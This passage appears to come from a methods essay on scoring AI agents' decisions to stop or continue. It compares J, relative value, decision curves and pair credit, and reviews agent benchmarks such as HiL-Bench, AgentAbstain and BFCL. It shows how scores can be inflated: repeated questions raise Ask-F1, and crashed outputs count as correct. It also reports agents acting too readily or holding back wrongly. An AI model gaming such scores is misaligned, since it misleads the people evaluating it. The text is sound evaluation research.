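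J also helps show what DPO did to the model. The 32B model had a J of 0.44 before training and 0.39 after DPO, while its accuracy fell much further, from 0.81 to 0.62. So the model lost only a little of its ability to tell the cases apart, and mainly swapped one kind of error for the other. Before giving up on the model, a developer who knew this might try making it more reluctant to stop.

These results don't show that the DPO model would be a good pharmacist. J gives a point of C and a point of S equal weight, so on this test one correct stop counts as much as 2.7 correct continues. In Finley's table, one correct tornado forecast counts as much as 54 correct forecasts of a quiet day in a district. Whether these weights are reasonable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

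### One macro-F1, two different models

*Harness Annealing* (Yang, Chai and Wen, October 2026) shows that a single combined score can hide information. The paper studies coding agents that answer questions about a software repository. Such agents usually run inside a harness, a program that keeps notes for the model, prescribes the order of work and checks draft answers. Yang, Chai and Wen train models in stages to do these things themselves.

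A test of whether a 9B model had learned to decide when to stop used 395 moments from recorded runs. At 319 of them the recorded agent went on to use a tool (continue), and at 76 it gave its final answer (stop). With the harness's instructions and notes removed from the model's input, macro-F1 was 64.43% at the first stage of training and 87.79% at the last.

Always continuing would get 44.7% on this test and the best coin 50%, so 64.43% is better than trivial. But what was the model doing? The paper also gives its accuracy on 160 moments late in the runs, which include all 76 stop cases, as 62.50%. Two very different sets of counts reproduce both figures:

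| | Right on continue cases (of 319) | Right on stop cases (of 76) | C | S | J | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rarely stops | 317 | 18 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.644 |
| Often stops too early | 222 | 57 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.644 |

The first model is close to always continuing. The second has almost twice the first's J, but its accuracy is below the 0.81 that always continuing would get. The researchers describe the training as a recovery of "stopping decisions", which fits the first row better, but we would need C and S to be sure.

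The improvement itself looks solid, because the same calculation for the last stage gives a J of either 0.68 or 0.84, both well above either starting value.

Yang, Chai and Wen note several caveats. The model sees the recorded agent's reasoning before it chooses, so the test doesn't show that it could have reached the choice through its own reasoning. Some cases may be easy because the recorded reasoning ends with a plan to answer, which reveals the label. The model doesn't run any tools. If its first predicted token isn't the marker for a tool call, the choice counts as a stop, even if what follows would not be a valid answer. The labels record what an earlier agent did, and nobody independently checked whether that agent had enough evidence. Training also lowered macro-F1 with the full instructions in place, from 95.71% to 93.95%.

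### Should there be one number at all?

The case for a single number is mostly practical, because somebody has to choose which version of a model to release, and C and S often rank the versions differently. Collot and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, argue for a single number when evaluating "judges", which are models or people that label other models' outputs as, for example, safe or unsafe. They want a score that doesn't depend on the mix of cases, doesn't change meaning when the two classes swap names, and counts performance on both classes. J meets all three requirements, as does balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so gives the same ranking. They recommend balanced accuracy because people find a scale from 0 to 1 familiar. The drawback is that flipping a coin scores 0.50 on this scale, which looks like half marks.

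They also point out that judges are often used to compare how frequently two models misbehave. If the true rates differ by some amount, the rates measured by a judge differ on average by J times that amount, so a judge with a low J makes different models look alike. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing among three judges by balanced accuracy identified the best one 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly at random, so about half of the judges were worse than chance, and the margins may be different when all the judges are competent.

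This argument doesn't transfer directly to stopping. In one of Collot and colleagues' real examples, judge A has a higher J than judge B (0.61 against 0.49) but makes 153 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 105 for judge B. They call A the better judge, and for comparing models it probably is. But a stopping policy acts on each decision, so 48 more errors per 1,000 cases might well matter more than a higher J.

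People have argued against using a single number for as long as the measures have existed. In 1893 the German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen called Gilbert's and Peirce's formulas ingenious but one-sided. He thought that finding one irreproachable number for the worth of a forecast was "almost as impossible as to estimate the value of a person". In the same paper in which he derived what became the Heidke score, Doolittle objected to averaging success rates over different classes of prediction. He wrote that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

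Hogan and colleagues point out that once p is fixed, a table of this kind has two free quantities, so one number can't describe it. They advise reporting a measure of bias next to any measure of skill. For a stopping policy, the bias is how its continue rate k compares with p. The DPO model continued on 41% of cases when it should have continued on 73%. The problem is easier to see from these two rates than from J = 0.39, because a policy with C and S exchanged would have the same J but continue on 77% of cases.

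The two rates don't need to be combined when one policy wins on both. For example, the 32B model trained with Learn-to-Ask beat the DPO model on both rates, and no choice of weights could reverse that. When each policy wins on one rate, J is the best default for ranking them, because a policy that decides by coin flip has an expected J of zero, however the coin is biased. Reports should give C, S and p alongside J, because readers can calculate every other score in this section from those three.

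## What if the two mistakes do not cost the same?

A pharmacist who stops asking questions too early may sell the wrong medicine, while one who asks an extra question loses half a minute. Accuracy counts both errors equally, and J weights them only by how rare each kind of case is in the test. To use other weights, let *a* be the loss from each premature stop and *b* the loss from each failure to stop, in money, minutes or any other unit.

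A policy stops too early on a share p(1 − C) of all cases and goes on too long on a share (1 − p)(1 − S). Its expected loss per case is therefore

loss = p(1 − C)a + (1 − p)(1 − S)b

Always continuing therefore loses (1 − p)b, and always stopping loses pa. Someone who knows a, b and p but can't read the cases would pick the policy with the smaller loss.

The formula assigns no cost to right decisions, even though a necessary question takes time, because a and b are the *extra* costs of the wrong choice over the right one on the same case. Costs that every policy incurs drop out of the comparison.

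### Relative value

The *relative value* V of a policy is the share of the better constant policy's loss that it removes:

V = 1 − loss / min(pa, (1 − p)b)

A perfect policy has V = 1 and the better constant policy has V = 0. A policy with a negative V does more harm than that constant policy, which makes the same decision in every case.

Suppose the two constant policies lose the same amount, so that pa = (1 − p)b = m. The loss formula then becomes m(1 − C) + m(1 − S), or m(2 − C − S). Dividing by m gives

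V = 1 − (2 − C − S) = C + S − 1 = J

So J is the relative value for somebody to whom the two constant policies are equally bad. For anybody else, let x = pa / ((1 − p)b), the loss from always stopping divided by the loss from always continuing. Then

- if x is above 1, always continuing is the better constant policy, and V = S − (1 − C)x
- if x is below 1, always stopping is the better one, and V = C − (1 − S)/x.

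Both lines give V = J at x = 1, and V falls as x moves away from 1 in either direction, unless the policy never makes the error whose relative cost is rising. J is therefore the highest relative value that a policy with a given C and S can have. V reaches zero at x = S/(1 − C) and x = (1 − S)/C. Multiplying these limits by (1 − p)/p gives the break-even values of the cost ratio a/b.

### Break-even ratios for the pharmacy models

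The 7B model from the pharmacy study was tested at p = 0.727. At that value, the constant policies tie when a/b = 0.273/0.727, or about 0.38. Before training, the model had C = 0.975 and S = 0.155, so it beats always continuing only when a/b is below (0.155/0.025) × 0.3755, or about 2.3. After training, it had C = 0.944 and S = 0.926, which raises the limit to (0.926/0.056) × 0.3755, or about 6.2.

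| a/b | Better constant policy | V, untrained | V, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Always stop | −2.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.38 | Tie | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 1 | Always continue | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Always continue | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 5 | Always continue | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | Always continue | −0.51 | −0.57 |

The row for a/b = 5 follows from the error counts. Per thousand cases, the trained model stops too early 41 times and goes on too long 20 times, for a weighted total of 41 × 5 + 20 = 225. The total is 273 for always continuing and 18 × 5 + 231 = 321 for the untrained model.

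In the last row, the trained model is worse than the untrained one. Training helps only if a premature stop is less than about 9.3 times as bad as an unneeded question.

These limits are imprecise because they depend on a small number of premature stops. If each of the 400 test conversations contributes one stop case, the untrained model stopped too early about 27 times. If the cases are also independent, a 95% interval for the limit runs from about 1.5 to 3.6 for the untrained model and from about 4.8 to 8 for the trained model.

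So when premature stops do enough harm, always continuing is the better policy, even though its J is zero. J can also be misleading when comparing two real models. The 32B DPO model had a J of 0.39, three times the untrained 7B model's 0.13. But if the two errors are equally harmful, the DPO model has the lower relative value, −0.41 compared with 0.09.

Wei and colleagues didn't measure a/b for real pharmacists, but their reward implies a value. A wrong decision loses the points the right one would have earned, which is 4 for a stop and between 2 and 4 for a continue with a single question. That puts a/b between 0.5 and 1, so the training penalized a premature stop no more than an unneeded question. A pharmacist worried about selling the wrong medicine might put the ratio well above 6.

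That wouldn't justify using a program with real customers if it never stops. The test counts one wrong decision per stop case for a program that always continues, but in live use b has to include everything that follows until something else ends the run, such as a step limit or the customer leaving. This can make b much larger than it would be for a single question.

### Relative value in weather forecasting

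Weather forecasters judge forecasts against constant policies in the same way. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) applies this comparison to ensemble forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An ensemble system runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and uses the share of runs that produce an event as the event's probability.

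Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay to protect against an event, such as ice on the roads, or do nothing and suffer a larger loss if it happens. The baseline is the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting. V is the user's saving over that baseline, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. V is highest for users whose cost of protection divided by their loss (the *cost-loss ratio*) equals the frequency of the event, and for them it equals J.

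Richardson cites a cost-loss ratio of 0.125 for winter road gritting, so if gritting costs 1, ice on an ungritted road costs 8. Gritting would have cost 1 on an icy night anyway, so missing the ice costs an extra 7, while gritting a dry road costs an extra 1. By the same calculation, a ratio of 0.03, from a study of raisin drying, makes a miss about 32 times as costly as a false alarm.

A forecast can have skill and still be useless to many people. For one set of yes/no rain forecasts five days ahead, users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. According to ECMWF's *decisions decisions*, a user for whom the forecasts have negative value should go back to the constant strategy.

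Probabilities help because each user can choose when to act. The same works for stopping. Suppose that a policy estimates a probability *q* that the present case is a stop case. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − q)a and continuing has an expected cost of qb, so it should stop only if

q > a / (a + b)

With a/b = 5 the threshold is 0.83, and with a/b = 10 it is 0.91. If the estimates are sound but never reach the threshold, the right policy never stops, even though it reads every case. The negative values in the pharmacy table therefore apply to the models' fixed verdicts. A version with an adjustable threshold could avoid them by stopping less often. In Richardson's rain example, the probabilities were worth more than the yes/no forecasts to every user who chose the right threshold.

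Richardson argues that the formula for relative value still holds if each of the four outcomes has its own cost, or if "utility", a number for how much the user prefers each outcome, replaces money. A user who dreads a large loss then acts at a lower probability. He makes this argument in reply to the objection that relative value reduces everything to money and assumes that people care only about their average expense.

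The reply holds only if the consequences stay the same from one decision to the next, which is doubtful for stopping. Recommending a medicine after one question is probably riskier than doing so after four. If two policies make their premature stops at different points, they need different values of a.

Another objection is that the published value is a best case. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, points out that users have to set their thresholds from past forecasts. They may get less than the published value if conditions change or if the past sample was small. Testing the threshold on new cases shows how much of the value remains.

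Pooling forecasts from different climates creates a harder problem. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes two imaginary islands, one usually warm and one usually cold, where nobody can predict the weather from day to day. Forecasts drawn at random from each island's own climate have no skill on either island. But when the two sets are pooled, standard scores show skill, which grows as the difference between the climates grows. Hamill and Juras expect economic value to have the same fault.

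Pooling can also inflate J for stopping decisions. Suppose one group of customers produces 90 continue cases and 10 stop cases, and another produces 10 continue cases and 90 stop cases. A rule that always continues with the first group and always stops with the second has C = S = 0.9 on the pooled cases, so J = 0.8, but its J within each group is zero. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately, then averaging the scores if a single number is necessary.

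### Decision curves in medicine

In medicine, the constant policies are to treat everybody or to treat nobody. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) sought a way to evaluate medical predictions by their consequences without the extra data that a full decision analysis often needs. They first applied their method to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles.

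The method starts from a *threshold probability*, the lowest risk at which a patient would want treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. Among 100 men with a 20% risk, 20 have cancer and 80 don't. If he is indifferent between having a biopsy and not having one at that risk, then for him 20 missed cancers are as bad as 80 unnecessary biopsies, so one missed cancer is four times as bad as one unnecessary biopsy.

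*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula for a model's *net benefit*. If "treat" corresponds to "continue", it is

net benefit = pC − (1 − p)(1 − S)w

where w is the odds at the threshold, which equals b/a. Treating nobody scores 0 and treating everybody scores p − (1 − p)w. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with both constant policies drawn in for comparison.

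Net benefit equals p − loss/a, so it always ranks policies in the same order as the loss formula. Accuracy also ranks them in that order when a = b, which is why *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) treats accuracy as a special case of net benefit.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, show that picking the cut-off by J instead can make a model do worse than a constant policy. They used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. Their fuller model used age, sex, weight, cholesterol and blood pressure. When the cut-off was adjusted to each patient's threshold, the model beat both treating everybody and treating nobody for thresholds from roughly 15% to 50%. J was highest at a cut-off of 30.6%. With the cut-off fixed there, the model's net benefit quickly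 fell below that of treating everybody or nobody as the patient's threshold moved away from 30.6%.

They also object that the size of a difference in net benefit depends on which outcome counts as positive. Suppose half the patients have a disease, and one test for it has 90% sensitivity and specificity while another has 99%. At a threshold of 10%, the better test's net benefit is 0.05 higher when calculated for the treated patients and 0.45 higher when calculated for the untreated. The ranking is the same, but a doctor who saw only the first figure might decide that the better test wasn't worth buying.

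Rousson and Zumbrunn propose adding the two versions together, but admit that the sum may still be hard to interpret. Relative value avoids the problem because swapping the names of the two classes does not change it. In medicine it is called "relative utility". *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives the same two formulas for it as above, one for each default.

A model has to beat both constant policies. In *Machine Learning Stratification of Periodontal and Cerebrovascular Disease Status*, a model generally did better than treating everybody but gained little over treating nobody at several thresholds. The researchers concluded that the results didn't establish clinical utility.

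### When the continue share changes

Break-even ratios depend on p, so they can change between the test and real use. If the trained 7B model keeps its C and S, its break-even ratio rises from 6.2 to 16.5 when half of the cases are continue cases, and falls to 1.8 when 90% are. At 98%, as in long coding runs, the ratio is 0.34, so the model would beat always continuing only if a premature stop were less than about a third as bad as a failure to stop.

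Rousson and Zumbrunn note that sensitivity and specificity are still valid estimates in medical studies with an artificial prevalence, but that calculating net benefit requires the true prevalence from another source. If the true prevalence is unknown, they suggest repeating the calculation over a plausible range.

This works if the sick and healthy people in the study resemble sick and healthy people elsewhere. The same condition applies to C and S. If a tester discards half of the continue cases at random, p changes, but the remaining cases are as hard as before, so C stays the same apart from chance. In real use, p usually changes for a reason that also changes the cases. If customers start giving more detail in their first message, there will be fewer continue cases, and a larger share of them will be missing only one fact. Those are probably the cases where a model is most likely to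 stop too early.

Suppose the trained model continues correctly on 99% of the easy cases, where much is missing, and on 85% of the hard ones, where one fact is missing. If two thirds of the continue cases are easy, C is about 0.94. If only one third are, C falls to about 0.90, and the break-even ratio would drop from about 6 to 3.4 even with p still at 0.727. A tester who corrects only for p would miss this drop, so testers should report C separately for easy and hard cases, or recompute it on cases from the new setting.

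### One cost ratio or a range?

Only the ratio of a to b matters, which helps because nobody knows either value. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* suggests estimating the ratio by asking about common medical practice. A pharmacy could ask its staff how many unneeded questions they would accept to prevent one premature recommendation. For a coding agent, a developer can at least get the running costs from a bill.

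People will still disagree, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* warns that a single threshold is unlikely to suit everybody. It advises choosing the threshold before the analysis, after talking to clinical experts and patients. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots a decision curve for thresholds from 5% to 95%, but the researchers committed in advance to interpreting only those from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral for expert review or a tissue test, and at 30% it counts 2.33 times as much.

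Averaging over every possible cost-loss ratio avoids having to choose one, but it gives weight to users who may not exist. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score, a common measure of probability forecasts, equals the overall value for users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios. For heavy rain, which occurred in 2% of cases, that score was 0.06, while the users who benefited most got a value of about 0.6. The few real cost-loss ratios that Richardson found were mostly low, and users with low ratios are the ones who benefit from forecasts of a rare event.

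For a published test of stopping, it is better to report a range of ratios than a single one, so that readers can check whether their own ratio falls inside it. The two break-even values give the range compactly. The trained 7B model beats both constant policies when a/b is between about 0.03 and 6.2, and the untrained one does so between about 0.33 and 2.3.

A developer who has to set a threshold or decide which model to release needs a single ratio, and should choose it before seeing the scores. Otherwise the developer can too easily pick a ratio that favors the model they prefer. For example, the trained pharmacy model beats the untrained one at a/b = 5 but loses to it at a/b = 10.

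## How are continue cases and stop cases built?

The pharmacy labels depend on what one pharmacist did. Testers can avoid relying on an expert's habits by building the cases themselves, so that the right choice follows from how they built each case. Some remove information from a task that an agent could otherwise solve. Others freeze a run at a moment when they know whether the work is finished, or write two versions of a case that differ in one decisive fact. All three methods can produce wrong labels.

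### Removing information from solvable tasks

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, start with tasks that language models can already solve and take away things the models need. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. Their benchmark, HiL-Bench ("human in the loop"), has 300 tasks. Half are coding tasks in real software projects, and half ask the agent to turn a plain-English question into a database query. They build it in four steps:

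1. They pick tasks that top models solve about 85% of the time, within three attempts, when they have all the information.
2. Trained annotators put three to five gaps, called *blockers*, into each task, for a total of 1,131. A blocker can be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. One database question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick.
3. The annotators store the answer to each blocker where the agent can't see it. The agent can ask questions through a tool, and a language model behind the tool returns the stored answer if the question targets a blocker. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".
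4. Each task must pass two admission tests. Without the question tool, reference models may solve it at most 5% of the time. With every answer supplied, at least one model must solve it close to 90% of the time.

Here, asking counts as continuing, and going ahead on a guess counts as stopping too early. The admission tests are the evidence for the labels. If models almost never succeed without asking but usually succeed once they have the answers, they fail because they lack that information.

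However, the tests apply to whole tasks, not to single blockers. If a task has four blockers and a model can guess each one correctly 47% of the time, it gets all four right only 0.47⁴ = 4.9% of the time. The task therefore passes the first test even though each blocker is fairly easy to guess. Annotators are supposed to reject blockers this easy to guess, such as a retry limit that most programmers would set to three, so the label on each blocker depends on their judgement.

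In a check against human labels, the question tool recognised 91% of relevant questions, so an agent sometimes asks one and gets nothing back.

### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The precision term penalises agents that ask about everything. If an agent resolves four of a task's five blockers by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%.

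As written, the formula rewards repeated questions, because precision counts every question the tool accepts as relevant, including rewordings of questions it has already answered. If the agent in the example rephrased one of its good questions 46 times, its precision would rise to 50/96 and its Ask-F1 to 63%, even though it would learn nothing new.

The table shows results for four models from early 2026. "Passed" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

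| Model | Tasks | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
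| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

All four models did far worse when they had to find the gaps themselves. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although the average task had four blockers and each needed its own question. GPT-5.5, released later, did much better on the coding tasks, passing 32% of them with an Ask-F1 of 48%.

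An agent with a higher Ask-F1 doesn't always finish more tasks. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four and the highest pass rate. One reason is that useless questions lower Ask-F1 but don't stop an agent from solving the task. Chance may be another reason, since 9.4% of 150 tasks is only about 14.

### No task where asking nothing is right

Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so none tests whether an agent can recognise that it already has everything it needs and ask nothing. Precision partly covers this, because it penalises useless questions in tasks that also need useful ones. But an agent that starts every task with a question, needed or not, never faces a task where it should ask none.

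The missing cases would be easy to add because Trinh and colleagues already run each task with all the answers supplied. If they also offered the question tool in those runs, every question would be unnecessary, and an agent's S would be the share of tasks on which it asked nothing.

The gap affects how to read their training experiment. They trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. The model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had resolved. Precision, recall and pass rate all rose on the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also raised Ask-F1 on coding tasks, and vice versa.

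Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. That may be right, but the reward also encourages questions that will probably fail. With four blockers, a question that resolves a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points and one that doesn't loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. Since every training and test task had blockers, the experiment can't show whether the model would refrain from asking when nothing is missing.

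Some tests have the opposite gap. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) collects 200 coding tasks in which the reported bug is already fixed, so the right choice is to change nothing. An agent that never edits code would get full marks on all 200. Telling agents to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but they then also left the code alone when a partly fixed bug still needed a patch. Without the partly fixed bugs, the instruction would have looked like an improvement with no downside.

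### Freezing a run at a known point

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) builds both kinds of case from the same tasks. A program generates eight small artificial worlds, each with its own data, and sets six kinds of task in each, such as looking up a value, ranking items or noticing that data are missing. Two separately written programs compute the answer to each of the 48 tasks, and Liu keeps a task only if the two answers match.

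For each task, Liu then prepares nine snapshots of an agent that is about to finish. In the clean snapshot, the agent has evidence for every part of its answer, so the right choice is to stop. The other eight are copies with one fault each, so the right choice is to continue. In one the agent has left out part of the answer, in another it has changed a number after retrieving it, and in a third it cites a tool result that doesn't exist. Liu uses the 12 tasks from two of the worlds for development and the 36 from the other six for the final test, which has 36 stop cases and 288 continue cases.

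These labels are true because the tester either planted the fault or knows there isn't one. But they depend on the written list of what each answer must contain, and if the list omits a requirement, a "clean" snapshot may be unfinished. The faults also include only mistakes that somebody thought of in advance.

Liu used the snapshots to test *evidence-carrying termination* (ECT), a rule under which an agent may finish only by submitting a certificate. For each claim in the answer, the certificate names the tool results that support it and the calculation that derives the claim from them. A separate program checks the certificate and repeats the calculation. If anything fails, the agent has to continue.

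Liu compared ECT with six other policies. Three were simple: accept the agent's signal that it is done, let the agent check itself, or apply a permissive rule of thumb. The main comparison was with the "critic core", the part of an existing program that approves or rejects finished work. The other two were a language model reading the full record and a reference policy with access to the right answers. Some policies could also give up on the task by returning a third verdict, STUCK. In the table, STUCK counts as a wrong stop. The table also adds the always-continue policy for comparison.

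| Policy | Finished wrongly (of 288) | Gave up wrongly (of 288) | C | S | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Each of the three simple policies | 252 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Critic core | 252 | 36 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model with full record | 56 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Reference with right answers | 144 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
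| ECT | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Liu's main measure is the number of continue cases on which a policy wrongly finishes. Liu points out that a policy that always continues gets a perfect score of zero, so he reports errors on clean snapshots separately.

The critic core never chose to continue, so it is a constant policy on these snapshots. The headline comparison, 0 wrong finishes for ECT and 252 for the critic core, is therefore weak evidence of how ECT would compare with a competent alternative. The language model with the full record is a more useful comparison because it had some skill, although it chose not to finish half of the clean snapshots.

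ECT's perfect score should also be interpreted with care, because the faults closely match the verifier's checks. ECT accepted all 36 snapshots with a missing part when Liu switched off the check for missing parts, and all 36 with an altered value when he switched off the repeated calculation. Liu acknowledges that this design favours ECT and doesn't show how ECT would handle unknown kinds of error.

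A second study with live agents is better evidence. It used new tasks and included three kinds of fault that weren't in the first study. Agents started 66 runs from an incomplete state and 66 from a clean one. With ECT, none of the 66 incomplete runs ended in an unsupported answer, compared with 40 when the critic core ran inside its usual controller. Agents with ECT also reached slightly more supported answers across all 132 runs (97, compared with 92), but they made about 0.9 more decisions per run.

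### Outputs that fail

When a policy's output is unusable because the connection drops or the reply doesn't follow the required format, Liu counts it as "continue". This makes sense in a deployed system, where a crash shouldn't let an agent stop. But on a test, it means that failed outputs are scored as correct on continue cases.

Suppose a share *f* of outputs fail, whatever the case. If the policy has rates C and S when it works, its measured rates are

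C′ = C + f(1 − C)

S′ = (1 − f)S

so C goes up, S goes down, and J shrinks to (1 − f)J. Take a policy with C = 0.8 and S = 0.6 on Liu's mix of cases, where 89% are continue cases. Its accuracy is 0.78. If a fifth of its outputs now fail, C rises to 0.84, S falls to 0.48 and accuracy *rises* to 0.80. A program that crashed every time would have C = 1 and no wrong finishes at all.

The rule hardly affected Liu's snapshot results. Of the 324 calls to the language model that read the full record, one failed permanently, and every reply could be parsed. One case can change C by at most 0.003 and S by at most 0.03. The rule could have a large effect with less reliable models, so testers should report how many outputs failed on each kind of case.

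Counting failed outputs as stops adds to S. The coding-agent test by Yang, Chai and Wen did this for any reply that didn't begin with a tool call. The simplest neutral choice is to count a failed output as wrong on both continue and stop cases.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two cases that differ only in one fact, which changes the right choice. In the pharmacy example, a customer with a cold says whether the cough is dry in one case but not in the other. The pharmacist should recommend a medicine in the first case and ask another question in the second.

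The method comes from tests of language understanding. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed that experts build contrast sets, which are groups of similar test items around the point where the right answer changes. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly. A model that relies on a misleading cue, such as a word that usually goes with one answer, tends to give the same answer to every item, so it fails the set. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) defines a model's consistency as the share of sets it gets entirely right, and calculates which consistency scores are possible at a given accuracy.

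For pairs, this score is called *pair credit*. A constant policy gets one case right in every pair, so it scores zero. A policy that continues at random with probability *q* gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 0.25. Any policy that uses only information the two cases share also scores zero, because it makes the same choice on both. That includes a clock policy if the two cases come at the same step.

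Pair credit can't exceed the smaller of C and S, and it can't be less than C + S − 1, which is J. If success on one case is independent of success on the other, pair credit is about C × S.

Pair credit, like the harmonic mean of C and S, can rank a policy with a little skill below a fair coin. This happens because pair credit gives the coin 0.25 and a constant policy 0.

### A test of agents that uses pair credit

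*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of task versions for agents that can send emails, move money or change files. The agent should carry out one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The versions might differ by a missing name, a broken tool or a conflict between two records. This poses the same scoring problem as stop-or-continue decisions, although refusing isn't quite the same as continuing to gather information.

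Language models generated the pairs. To check the labels, the researchers ran the planned solution to each task that the agent should carry out, and had a second model look for reasons why the other version might be doable. Three people then reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94%, 96% and 98% of them as well designed. The remaining errors affect pair credit because even a perfect agent gets no credit for a pair with one wrong label.

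The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. The table compares some of the published scores with the product of the two separate rates.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Product | Pair credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
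| Mean of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 47.6% | 45.7% |

Pair credit is close to the product of the two rates in every row, so it adds very little to them here. It also doesn't show that the top two models fail differently, with Gemini acting too readily and Opus holding back more. The benefit of matched pairs seems to come mainly from how testers build them, and the two rates alone would show that benefit.

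Liu and colleagues leave out any pair with a failed run. They count a run as failed if it loses its connection, reaches the turn limit, or ends in a refusal under a provider's own content policy. Leaving these pairs out by default can hide real mistakes, because an agent that uses up all its turns on a hopeless task has failed to give up when it should.

### How a pair's label goes wrong

Some benchmarks already contain matched pairs that nobody has scored as pairs. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found such pairs in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely cited test of how models use software tools. Part of BFCL takes complete dialogues and removes either a value from the user's request or a tool from the model's list. The benchmark defines asking as the correct response to these changes, but its official scorer skips that turn, so asking does not raise a model's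 score.

Liu and Han checked whether models attempted an action with real effects, such as placing an order, on a complete turn and on its incomplete version. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete turns and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. The average of the two rates, 80.7%, was the highest of seven models, although the official score on the same incomplete dialogues ranked GPT-5.4 sixth. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but the average barely changed because the model acted more often on both kinds of turn.

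Removing a fact doesn't always change the right choice, so Liu and Han had to examine the pairs closely. They began with 365 pairs whose text and reference solutions matched.

- In 134 pairs, the reference solution for the complete turn took no action that counts, usually because it only looked something up. Not acting was therefore right on both sides. If they had kept these pairs, a model that never acts would have been right 69% of the time instead of 50%.
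- In 8 pairs, the model didn't need the missing fact or could find it elsewhere. In two of them the missing fact was the user's own ID, when the user was already logged in.
- In 27 pairs, the turn also asked for something that the model could do anyway. The tool for locking a car's doors might be missing, for instance, while the user also wanted the parking brake on.

They dropped the first two groups, leaving 223 pairs. They kept the 27 but also published a second score that doesn't penalise the steps a model could properly take. GPT-5.4 came first on both scores.

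### How many cases are enough?

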